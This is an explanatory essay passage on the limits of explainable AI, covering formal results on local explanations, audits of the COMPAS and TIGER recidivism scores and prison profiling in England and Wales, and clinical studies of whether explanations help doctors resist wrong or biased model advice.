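| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
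| Anchor with exactly 100% precision | | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth, and smooth functions in general | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest possible counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, and smooth functions in general |

Gradients fail because a function can have tiny wiggles. Wiggles too small to notice can give a straight line almost any slope at a single point, so the slope there no longer indicates the line's overall direction.

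SHAP values are less obviously local, since they average over many invented people. But they depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the person concerned. A deep enough tree can match that average and those outputs and still give any outputs to a random sample of other people. In an additive model, SHAP recovers exactly what the man's age adds to his score, apart from a constant. If the age curve can jump freely, though, that doesn't show what a slightly different age would add. Someone who can see the whole curve can read that from it.

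Two kinds of explanation can guarantee the model's decision across a whole region of cases. If an anchor has 100% precision, everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. If a counterfactual is the nearest one to a person, everyone closer to him than that counterfactual gets the same decision as he did. Neither is easy to obtain for a black box. The anchor program accepts 95% precision and estimates it from samples, while counterfactual programs search by trial and error and so can't rule out a nearer counterfactual.

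An explanation can be faithful without being informative. "You scored 70 because the model's output for you was 70" is faithful, but the man learns nothing new from it. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as a minimum requirement, since an informative explanation can still be useless to the person who gets it.

Their standard is demanding because an explanation counts only if it excludes something with certainty, whereas people usually reason from what is likely. If most trees that developers train treat a man of 41 much like a man of 40, the counterfactual is decent evidence about 41-year-olds, even though an unusual tree could contradict it. The researchers leave such probable conclusions to future work. Their results also cover only tables of facts, not text or language models.

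### Simple models, steady models and guarantees

The best reply to the critics is in the right-hand column of the table. The results in *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) give some idea of how much simplicity helps in practice. Katakam trained neural networks on three artificial tasks with 20 features, most of them noise. Each task was built from a known formula, so Katakam knew which features mattered in each case. The rank correlation between LIME's scores and the true ones was 0.70 when the formula was linear, but only 0.23 when it multiplied features together. SHAP's correlation fell less, from 0.64 to 0.47. For the more complicated formulas, however, Katakam defined the true score as a feature's slope times its value. SHAP doesn't try to measure that, so part of its shortfall may come from the definition.

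Günther and colleagues suspect that a model can have useful explanations for every case only if it is already simple. People could often read a simple model without help, which supports Rudin, but "simple" here also includes models that are merely steady, meaning that their output changes slowly as their inputs change. A neural network with millions of parameters can be steady, and nobody could read it. For such a model, a post-hoc explanation with a guarantee of steadiness could give people information they couldn't get otherwise.

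For example, suppose the cut-off is 50 and the man of 30 learns that he would have scored 44 at the age of 40. He also learns that the model's score is guaranteed never to change by more than 2 points per year of age. He can work out that men with his record aged 38 to 42 score at most 48, so the model classes them all as low-risk. Without the guarantee, he would know only about men aged 40.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to certify how stable explanations are. Earlier methods required heavy smoothing, which made models less accurate, and their guarantees were often very conservative. The new method gives probabilistic guarantees for any feature attribution. In tests on images and text, mild smoothing gave a better balance between accuracy and stability. This is close to the remedy Günther and colleagues propose,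 but guaranteeing that an explanation is stable does not necessarily limit how fast the model's score changes.

Developers often don't need a guarantee that an explanation is accurate, because they can test their suspicions on the model itself. A prisoner would need that guarantee in the letter explaining his parole decision, and if the model is secret, he would also need a regulator or court to check that the guarantee is true.

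## What explanations have shown about parole and recidivism scores

Researchers and journalists have spent years trying to explain COMPAS without access to its inner workings. American courts and parole boards use its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its developer, Northpointe, collects 137 pieces of information about each person from criminal records and a questionnaire. One question is how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage. Northpointe turns this information into scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high.

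In 2016 Northpointe told ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, that education and employment were among the factors, but it kept the calculations secret. Its documentation does give the general form. For violent reoffending, the raw score is

$$-w_1(\text{age})-w_2(\text{age at first arrest})+w_3(\text{violence})+w_4(\text{work and education})+w_5(\text{noncompliance})$$

The last three terms are subtotals of questionnaire items. Northpointe doesn't publish the weights or how it calculates the subtotals. If the documentation is right, anyone who had both could work out a score with a calculator. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS from surveys and criminological research, without using any standard machine-learning program.

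### A regression with race in it

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with public criminal records. They then fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants. It estimated the probability $p$ that COMPAS would rate someone medium or high instead of low:

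$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.526+0.477\,(\text{black})+0.269\,(\text{number of priors})+\dots$$

The other inputs were sex, age in three bands, the seriousness of the charge, and whether police arrested the person again within two years. ProPublica reported that, with these factors held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

The 45% figure applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors who was charged with a felony and not arrested again. Under the formula, his chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. With ten priors, the chances would be 76% and 84%, a relative difference of only about 10%.

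This regression has the form of a surrogate model of COMPAS. Rudin objects that a surrogate could use race even if the model it imitates uses only age and criminal history, because both are correlated with race in the data.

A made-up score shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is 60 minus the person's age and uses nothing else. In the band from 25 to 45, the black defendants are 30 years old on average and the white defendants are 38, so their average scores are 30 and 22. A regression that includes race but records age only as a band treats all these people as the same age, so it attributes the 8-point gap to race.

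Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica made a mistake of this kind by assuming the wrong relationship between age and the score. To find the right one, they looked at the lowest raw score at each age. The people with these scores should have nothing on their record that raises them, so the scores should vary only with age. According to the documentation, they should fall on a straight line, but in the Broward data they followed a curve.

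Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve from everyone's score and found that the remainder did not have to depend on race, except through age and criminal history. This does not show that COMPAS ignores race. They had no data on defendants' answers to 22 questions about work, education and drug use, and they acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the reconstruction. If black defendants more often report trouble finding a well-paid job, their scores could be higher even if race is not an input.

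ProPublica's regression also included arrests that happened after COMPAS produced the scores, so COMPAS could not have used them. Including them is reasonable in a test of whether similar people got similar scores, though it makes little sense in an imitation of COMPAS. ProPublica's statement that race was "quite predictive of a higher score" correctly describes the scores, given the factors it measured. But Rudin is right that this doesn't establish that the formula uses race.

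The reconstruction also gave reason to doubt Northpointe's own description of COMPAS. Many researchers had published papers on COMPAS by 2020, but Rudin and colleagues say none had noticed the mismatch with the documentation. A defendant who relied on that description could have been misled about how much his age counted.

### What the error rates still show

For their other main finding, ProPublica's reporters followed 7,214 defendants for two years and counted how often the scores were wrong, so this finding doesn't depend on a surrogate.

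| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Arrested again, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high, and arrested again | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a medium or high score. This is true whatever formula COMPAS uses, but people disagree about whether it makes the score unfair. Northpointe used a different definition of fairness and rejected ProPublica's claims of bias. By the standard in the last row, a medium or high score corresponded to roughly the same risk for both groups, and if anything slightly understated the risk for black defendants.

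A score usually can't meet both standards when one group has a higher rearrest rate. Suppose police will rearrest 500 of the 1,000 people in one group and 400 of the 1,000 people in another. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested. In the first group, it flags 500 people, including 200 of the 500 who will not be rearrested (40%). In the second, it flags 400 people, including 160 of the 600 who will not be rearrested (27%). In Broward County, the rearrest rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

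Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard, so the gap in error rates is not evidence that race is in the formula. The gap still shows who is harmed by the mistakes, and a county could decide that this harm is unacceptable without knowing anything about the formula.

### Comparing the scores with what happened

Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana and colleagues designed a different audit of COMPAS in *Distill-and-Compare* (2018). They trained two readable additive models on the same facts about each person, one to predict the scores and the other to predict the actual outcomes. They then compared the curves the two models learned for each feature.

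An auditor might learn from the model of the scores that young people get higher scores, and can then compare it with the model of the outcomes to check whether the scores go up by more than the outcomes justify. For example, if the model of the scores added 10 points for being under 25 and the model of the outcomes added only 6 on the same scale, that would suggest that COMPAS puts too much weight on youth. The method needs only a set of scores and outcomes, so an auditor can use it without running COMPAS's secret model on invented cases.

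Rudin and colleagues think an additive model was probably the right type for imitating COMPAS, but that missing questionnaire answers undermine the comparison. In the example, if young people are more likely to be unemployed, the extra 4 points could come from their answers about work, and COMPAS might give youth itself the right weight. Tan and colleagues' statistical test for this problem indicated that the ProPublica data probably lacked at least one important feature that COMPAS uses. Their audit can therefore identify groups whose scores look too high, but it cannot show which part of the formula is responsible.

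### One wrong answer among 137

Unlike the auditors, a prisoner with a COMPAS score mainly needs to know whether his own form is correct and whether a mistake on it made a difference.

If 1% of entries are wrong, as Rudin assumes, and the errors are independent, about 73% of 130-item forms would contain at least one mistake ($1-0.99^{130}$). A rule list that needs only age, sex and number of priors would have a wrong input in about 3% of cases.

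Most mistakes probably don't change anyone's risk level. But if one in ten did, each item would have a 0.1% chance of a mistake that mattered, and about 12% of forms would still produce the wrong level. The 1% error rate per item is an assumption, and real errors may cluster on badly completed forms. Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low scores. Errors could explain these scores, but nobody outside the company can check.

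In *Code of Silence* (2017), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described how a New York parole board denied Glenn Rodriguez parole in 2016 despite his excellent record of rehabilitation. He had a high COMPAS score, and he found that one answer on his form was wrong. He couldn't show how much the answer had affected his score because the weights were secret, so he compared his form with other prisoners' forms and worked out that it probably mattered a lot. The board granted him parole after a later hearing.

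Rodriguez wanted a counterfactual explanation, the score he would have had with the right answer. Someone with access to the software could have found it by changing one entry and rerunning the program, without a surrogate model or the full formula. With the formula, though, he could have calculated the score himself.

The 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State v. Loomis* was partly about the same secrecy. A judge had referred to Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a secret method, and that it was wrong to take his sex into account. The court replied that he could check the questions and answers listed in his report. It let judges consider the scores, but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings with the scores, including one that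 the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

Rodriguez's case shows that the right to check the answers may be of little use. He checked them and found a mistake, but couldn't prove that it mattered. The warning doesn't help a judge much either, because it gives a reason to doubt the score but doesn't indicate whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

Publishing the formula would not by itself prevent mistakes. Rudin and colleagues mention a case in which someone miscalculated a transparent score, and a dangerous man was then released on bail and committed a murder. Somebody still has to check the form, and a defendant has no reason to report a mistake in his favour.

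### Louisiana's TIGER score

Louisiana gives its risk score, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry), far more power than the Wisconsin court allowed. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a federal grant of $1.75 million. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), they used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from the state's prisons. LSU put TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced.

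Its creators meant it to identify people who needed counselling, therapy or job training. The state began using it in parole decisions in 2018, as one factor among several. A 2024 law then made a low-risk score a condition for getting a hearing. Prisoners must also meet other conditions, such as three years without a disciplinary offence, although ProPublica, in an investigation with the local newsroom Verite News, called the score the sole measure of parole eligibility. Meeting the other conditions cannot make up for a moderate or high score. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had such scores, although some of them were ineligible for parole anyway.

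Calvin Alexander was one of them. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had completed anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, officials wrote to tell him that his score was moderate and he was no longer eligible.

TIGER may well be a simple formula. LSU described using logistic regression for versions it was developing in 2021, and a logistic regression with a few inputs is about as easy to read as a scorecard. But Alexander told reporters, "We have no idea of how they come up with these scores." Even if experts can read a model, a prisoner can't tell how it scored him if nobody shows it to him. Alexander can't read or write, so he would have needed someone to go through even a printed scorecard with him.

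A full explanation might not have helped Alexander get parole either. The inputs include the crimes a person committed, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. None of them records what someone has done in prison to change. Alexander had broken the terms of his parole after a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and past violations count heavily. A counterfactual explanation might have been that he would be eligible if he had kept those terms. That could be completely faithful to the model but give him no recourse, because he can't change what he did three decades ago. Officials told him that nothing he did could change his score.

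This is a difficult case for Rudin's argument that people can improve a well-designed score by improving what it measures. Facts about the past may predict rearrest well, so a formula can be accurate and readable and still give a prisoner no way to improve the score. Knowing the reasons for the score would help Alexander contest it only if an entry were wrong, for instance if the record showed a revocation that never happened.

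Before the law changed, the board could consider more than the score. In 2021 it heard Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar record. A prison warden praised his work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole. One success doesn't show that the score is inaccurate, since if 40 out of 100 people with a given score reoffend, 60 don't. But the score can't show who will reoffend, and at the hearing Allen could present evidence that the score left out.

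Knowing the inputs, even without their exact weights, does help people argue about the law itself. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, objects to using employment history because people from poor areas had fewer chances to work. She also notes that black and white people use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police arrest black people more often. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks that tying parole eligibility to a score prisoners can't lower may amount to retroactively increasing their punishment, which the US Constitution forbids.

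The rule was still in force according to the latest official account, the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report*. The board has also begun to review people whose risk scores bar them from a parole hearing but who will soon leave prison before their sentences end, because the law gives them time off for good behaviour. The board can't change their release dates, but it can add conditions to their supervision.

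In a later analysis, ProPublica and Verite News counted 185 prisoners paroled in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the previous two. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. The score can explain only part of the decline, because the 2024 law also requires a unanimous vote and Landry has appointed five of the board's seven members. The board also says an earlier reform had already released many of the prisoners with less serious convictions. Among people who got a hearing, the share granted parole rose from 21% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, according to figures in the annual report.

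### Profiling prisoners in England and Wales

Prisons in England and Wales use several scores for different decisions. The Offender Assessment System (OASys) combines staff judgements with statistical predictions of reoffending. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, reports that it profiles more than 1,300 people a day. Another tool recommends how secure a prison someone needs, using an estimate of how many violent incidents they will be involved in over the next year. Staff can override the recommendation.

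The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity, told a parliamentary inquiry that prisoners struggle to get false information removed from their OASys reports. Staff sometimes copy it from one report to the next, which makes the original mistake hard to trace. Copied errors are worse than the independent typing errors in Rudin's calculation, because the same error can affect every later assessment and may look more credible each time it appears.

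The trust also described an official review of the security tool. Black, minority ethnic and Muslim men are overrepresented in prison, especially in the higher security categories. The review found that the tool did not appear to have caused a small increase in this disparity, but had not reduced it either. The trust suspects that earlier intelligence reports about these men, which they can't effectively challenge, may be part of the cause. An accurate explanation of the tool could identify those reports but not show whether they were biased. Finding that out would mean investigating how staff wrote them.

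Some prisoners don't understand what officials want from them even when no software is involved. The trust found that people serving long sentences were often confused by instructions to reduce their "risk", because nobody had made clear what they were at risk of doing, to whom or in what circumstances. A list of feature scores would not clear this up if the risk was still undefined.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published its inquiry's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 14 September 2026. Witnesses had told the committee about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect black and minority ethnic people, but the committee did not carry out a new statistical audit of the tools. It concluded that gaps in the law may leave people harmed by AI without redress, and asked for an AI bill and a new regulator. It also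 said that having a human involved does not by itself make that involvement meaningful, as summarised in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a recommendation to require organisations to disclose when they use AI with significant effects on people, and to give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". This wording covers only a system's purpose, so a prison could comply by telling a man that software helps set his security category, without telling him why it recommended the highest one. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, but it had not published one by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

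## Whether explanations help doctors diagnose

A biopsy or a later test often shows whether a diagnosis was right, so researchers can measure the effect of explanations more easily for doctors than for parole boards. Three outcomes matter: accuracy (how often doctors get the diagnosis right), trust (how willing they are to rely on the model), and whether they reject the model's advice when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, or automation bias.

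One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 82 of 100 patients correctly and a model diagnoses 88. If the doctors copied the model every time, they would also diagnose 88 correctly and might report more trust in it. But they would make all 12 of its mistakes, including some they would have avoided alone. To do better than 88, they need to know which of the model's answers to reject, and an explanation might help them do so.

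### Many studies, few of them strong

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models. Of these studies, 33 had ten or fewer participants. The reviewers rated eight studies at low risk of bias, 13 at moderate and 31 at high (these add up to 52, so one of the counts must be wrong). The table shows the results of studies that measured an outcome directly.

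| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, mainly resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results on diagnosis are weaker evidence for explanations than they look. The reviewers accepted studies that compared doctors given both a prediction and an explanation with doctors given neither. In such a study, a good prediction alone could produce the whole gain.

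### What a heat map adds to a prediction

One study that the reviewers count as positive shows the problem. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents. Each read up to 25 brain MRIs and decided whether the patient's glioma, a type of brain tumour, was a lower-grade one or a glioblastoma, the highest grade. For each scan, they gave their own answer, and could then change it after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a heat map. The researchers had tested 16 methods of making the map and chosen the one that best reflected the model's decisions.

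The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the heat map added only one extra correct scan for every five doctors, which was not significant (p = 0.35). The model alone scored 88.0%, and the doctors did not significantly beat it even with both kinds of help. The heat maps led them to change only 13 of 759 answers, nine for the better and four for the worse. Jin and colleagues think the maps didn't help because they lacked explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that would help a doctor spot a wrong prediction.

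Heat maps seem to have helped radiologists much more in Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026), *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists looked for lung cancer in 912 CT images, first without heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time.

Because the same radiologists read the same images twice, differences in their skill or in the difficulty of the images can't explain the gain. But the reading with heat maps always came second, so the radiologists may have remembered some of the images or benefited from a second look, and people usually read familiar images faster. Nobody read the images twice without heat maps, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the second look.

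The radiologists also had no reading with the model's prediction but no heat map. The model was right about 99.5% of its test images, so a map that highlighted a tumour would largely have revealed a prediction that was almost always correct. Unlike the neurosurgeon study, this one therefore can't separate the value of the explanation from the value of the prediction. It also provides little evidence about the effect of wrong advice, because the model gave hardly any.

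The model's test set had 912 images, but they came from only 24 patients, 38 for each. The radiologists probably read the same set. An accuracy of 96.7% means about 30 mistakes, so a single difficult patient could account for all of them.

Results from working hospitals also conflict. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department that gave 45 physicians predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another study, doctors at three centres who used an explainable system to grade narrowed neck arteries made significantly better diagnoses.

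Explanations may help more when they name medical facts instead of highlighting pixels, as Cinà and colleagues argue. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a model that recommends insulin doses. Its explanations list the facts that raised or lowered the dose, such as yesterday's blood sugar, with scores from a method related to SHAP that also covers pairs of facts. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. On average, their doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The total improvement was significant, but the part from adding the explanation was not. The clinicians also always worked under the three conditions in this order, though with at least a week between readings.

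Endocrinologists had also adjusted the explanation method to agree with medical knowledge, for instance by discouraging explanations in which a rise in blood sugar lowers the dose. This makes the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the model. If the model did sometimes lower the dose because blood sugar had risen, the adjustment could hide that mistake from clinicians.

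### What doctors say about explanations

Doctors often like explanations that barely improve their accuracy. In the insulin study, average confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without help to 7.8 with the recommendation and 8.5 with the explanation. Greater confidence is welcome if the doses are better, but the study could not confirm that the explanations improved them beyond what the recommendation did.

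The neurosurgeons' trust followed a different course, rising from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw how well the model had done in tests. It was 6.6 after they had used the model's predictions and heat maps on 25 scans. Test results therefore raised their trust more than using the system did, as people who favour tested performance over explanations would hope. Most also felt little need for an explanation. When asked before each heat map whether they wanted to see it, 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than three scans in ten. The neurosurgeons were more likely to want one when the model disagreed with them.

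Doctors' opinions are also a poor guide to how well they understand a model. In one of the stronger studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood a model's outputs better than they did. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the output harder to understand and had no significant effect on trust. The clinicians also diagnosed less accurately than they did with the simplest version.

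### When the advice is wrong

Even experienced doctors can follow bad advice against their own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

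| Radiologists' experience | Correct without a wrong suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is the problem that explanations would have to solve. In the neurosurgeon study, they barely touched it. The totals that Jin and colleagues report make it possible to separate the scans the model got right from those it got wrong:

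| | Doctors alone | With prediction | With heat map as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 answers) | 86% correct | 91% correct | 92% correct |
| Model wrong (89 answers) | 56% correct | 47% correct | 48% correct |

The model's wrong predictions led doctors to abandon eight correct answers, and the heat maps restored a net total of one. The model was wrong on only three scans, so these results depend heavily on which scans those were.

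In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. After two cases without AI, each participant had six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see heat maps as well, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

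One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps showed the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in older patients. An attentive reader could in principle have noticed that the model was using bone density to diagnose a lung infection.

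| | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect. But even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. This is the strongest piece of evidence against relying on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them.

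Better-looking explanations may not solve this. Ud Din and colleagues mention an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical descriptions, did not make them rely less on incorrect suggestions, although the researchers had designed these explanations by hand instead of taking them from a model.

Doctors may reject bad advice without using the explanation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) studied 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse and a patient chart. The physicians prescribed fluids and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient with sepsis. They then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation next to four kinds of explanation and could change the doses. Eye-tracking glasses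 recorded where they looked.

The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to show whether this difference was real. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but they didn't look most at the ones they rated highly.

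The physicians' final noradrenaline doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations and only 0.04 away from the safe ones. They probably recognised many of the unsafe doses as wrong from the number alone. Their final fluid doses, though, were about equally far from the safe and unsafe recommendations. Every physician saw explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment what they would have prescribed without them.

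The insulin study is better evidence that doctors use some explanations. In ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanation with a faulty one, made by shuffling the scores among the facts. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior doctors, which wouldn't have happened if the clinicians had ignored the explanations. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much worse the doses became. The size of the effect is also very uncertain with only eight clinicians and ten cases. But the result suggests that an unfaithful explanation can do damage even when the model's recommendation is unchanged.

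### Written reasons from language models

A heat map doesn't show which feature of the highlighted area affected the model's output, so the doctor has to guess. A language model can give a reason in words, such as the presence of a mass, and the doctor can check whether the mass is there.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments of cases with images. One group had no AI help. The others saw a language model's diagnosis alone, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (p = 0.040), and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw the list (p = 0.004). LMU Klinikum (2026), the university hospital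 in Munich, reports that a diagnosis alone or a bare list could give doctors misplaced confidence in the model, while the reasoning helped them evaluate its suggestions critically.

This is the best recent result for explanations in medicine, and unlike the lung cancer study, the study included a group that saw only the AI's answer. The written reasoning can help even if it doesn't accurately describe the model's computation. If the text describes a fracture that the radiologist can't find, the radiologist has learned something useful about the diagnosis.

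A persuasive explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of radiologists reading chest images with a language model. When the model's written explanations were of higher quality, the radiologists rejected fewer of its correct suggestions but accepted more of its incorrect ones. More expert radiologists were better at resisting the incorrect suggestions. The two studies are compatible, since explanations can improve accuracy overall while making some mistakes harder to catch.

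Access to a language model is not enough by itself to improve doctors' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Half the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model therefore gained little from it even though it was better at the task, which is the opposite of over-reliance. GPT-4 is old by 2026 standards, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that later work suggests larger benefits when doctors are trained to use AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow.

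### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the quality of the model. Suppose a model is right in a share $p$ of cases. Its advice raises doctors' accuracy by $g$ percentage points in those cases and lowers it by $l$ points in the others. The overall change is

$$\Delta = p\,g-(1-p)\,l$$

In the neurosurgeon study, $g$ was about 5.4 and $l$ about 9.0. The model was right 88% of the time, and its predictions raised accuracy by about 3.7 points across all answers. (The rise from 82.5% to 87.7% is larger because it gives equal weight to every doctor, including six who dropped out early.) If the doctors had reacted the same way to a worse model, the benefit would have disappeared at a model accuracy of about 63%. An explanation that makes doctors follow advice more readily will therefore look helpful in a study with a good model and harmful in one with a bad model. An explanation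 that helps doctors tell good advice from bad would raise $g$ or lower $l$. Researchers can see this only if they report results separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

The doctor's expertise also matters. The junior clinicians in the insulin study gained most from good explanations and were hurt most by shuffled ones, probably because they had less knowledge to check them against. In the mammogram experiment, more experienced radiologists were misled less, but even the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study, also found much less automation bias among residents with more training, but it included only 20 residents, who read written cases instead of images.

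The kind of explanation probably matters too. Ud Din and colleagues found more consistently positive results for explanations that use examples, such as similar past cases, than for heat maps. They suggest that examples make doctors compare alternatives, whereas doctors can look at a heat map passively. In one study, similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 doctors from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten doctors did better when they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis.

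The review's strongest evidence for examples comes from an experiment in which counterfactual images beat LIME and another heat-map method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The 118 participants were not medical experts, although the review includes them in its total of 861 clinicians, so the result is less relevant to doctors than it seems. Explanations that refer to medical concepts also look promising. In one study, ten radiologists who read prostate MRIs rated heat maps poorly, while in another, seven scored the scans more accurately with interactive explanations based on concepts. The studies were small and had different designs, so the two methods should be compared directly.

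Hospitals can also reduce over-reliance by rewording a model's advice rather than explaining it. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and asked whether to send medical help or the police. A biased model suggested the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When it recommended calling the police, the odds that clinicians would do so were multiplied by 2.8. When it only flagged a risk of violence, the flag had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.87), and the clinicians' decisions showed no significant racial or religious bias. But the softer wording also weakened the effect of good advice. With an unbiased model, a recommendation multiplied the odds by 2.7 and a flag by only 1.6.

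## Why input-based explanations weaken on very large language models

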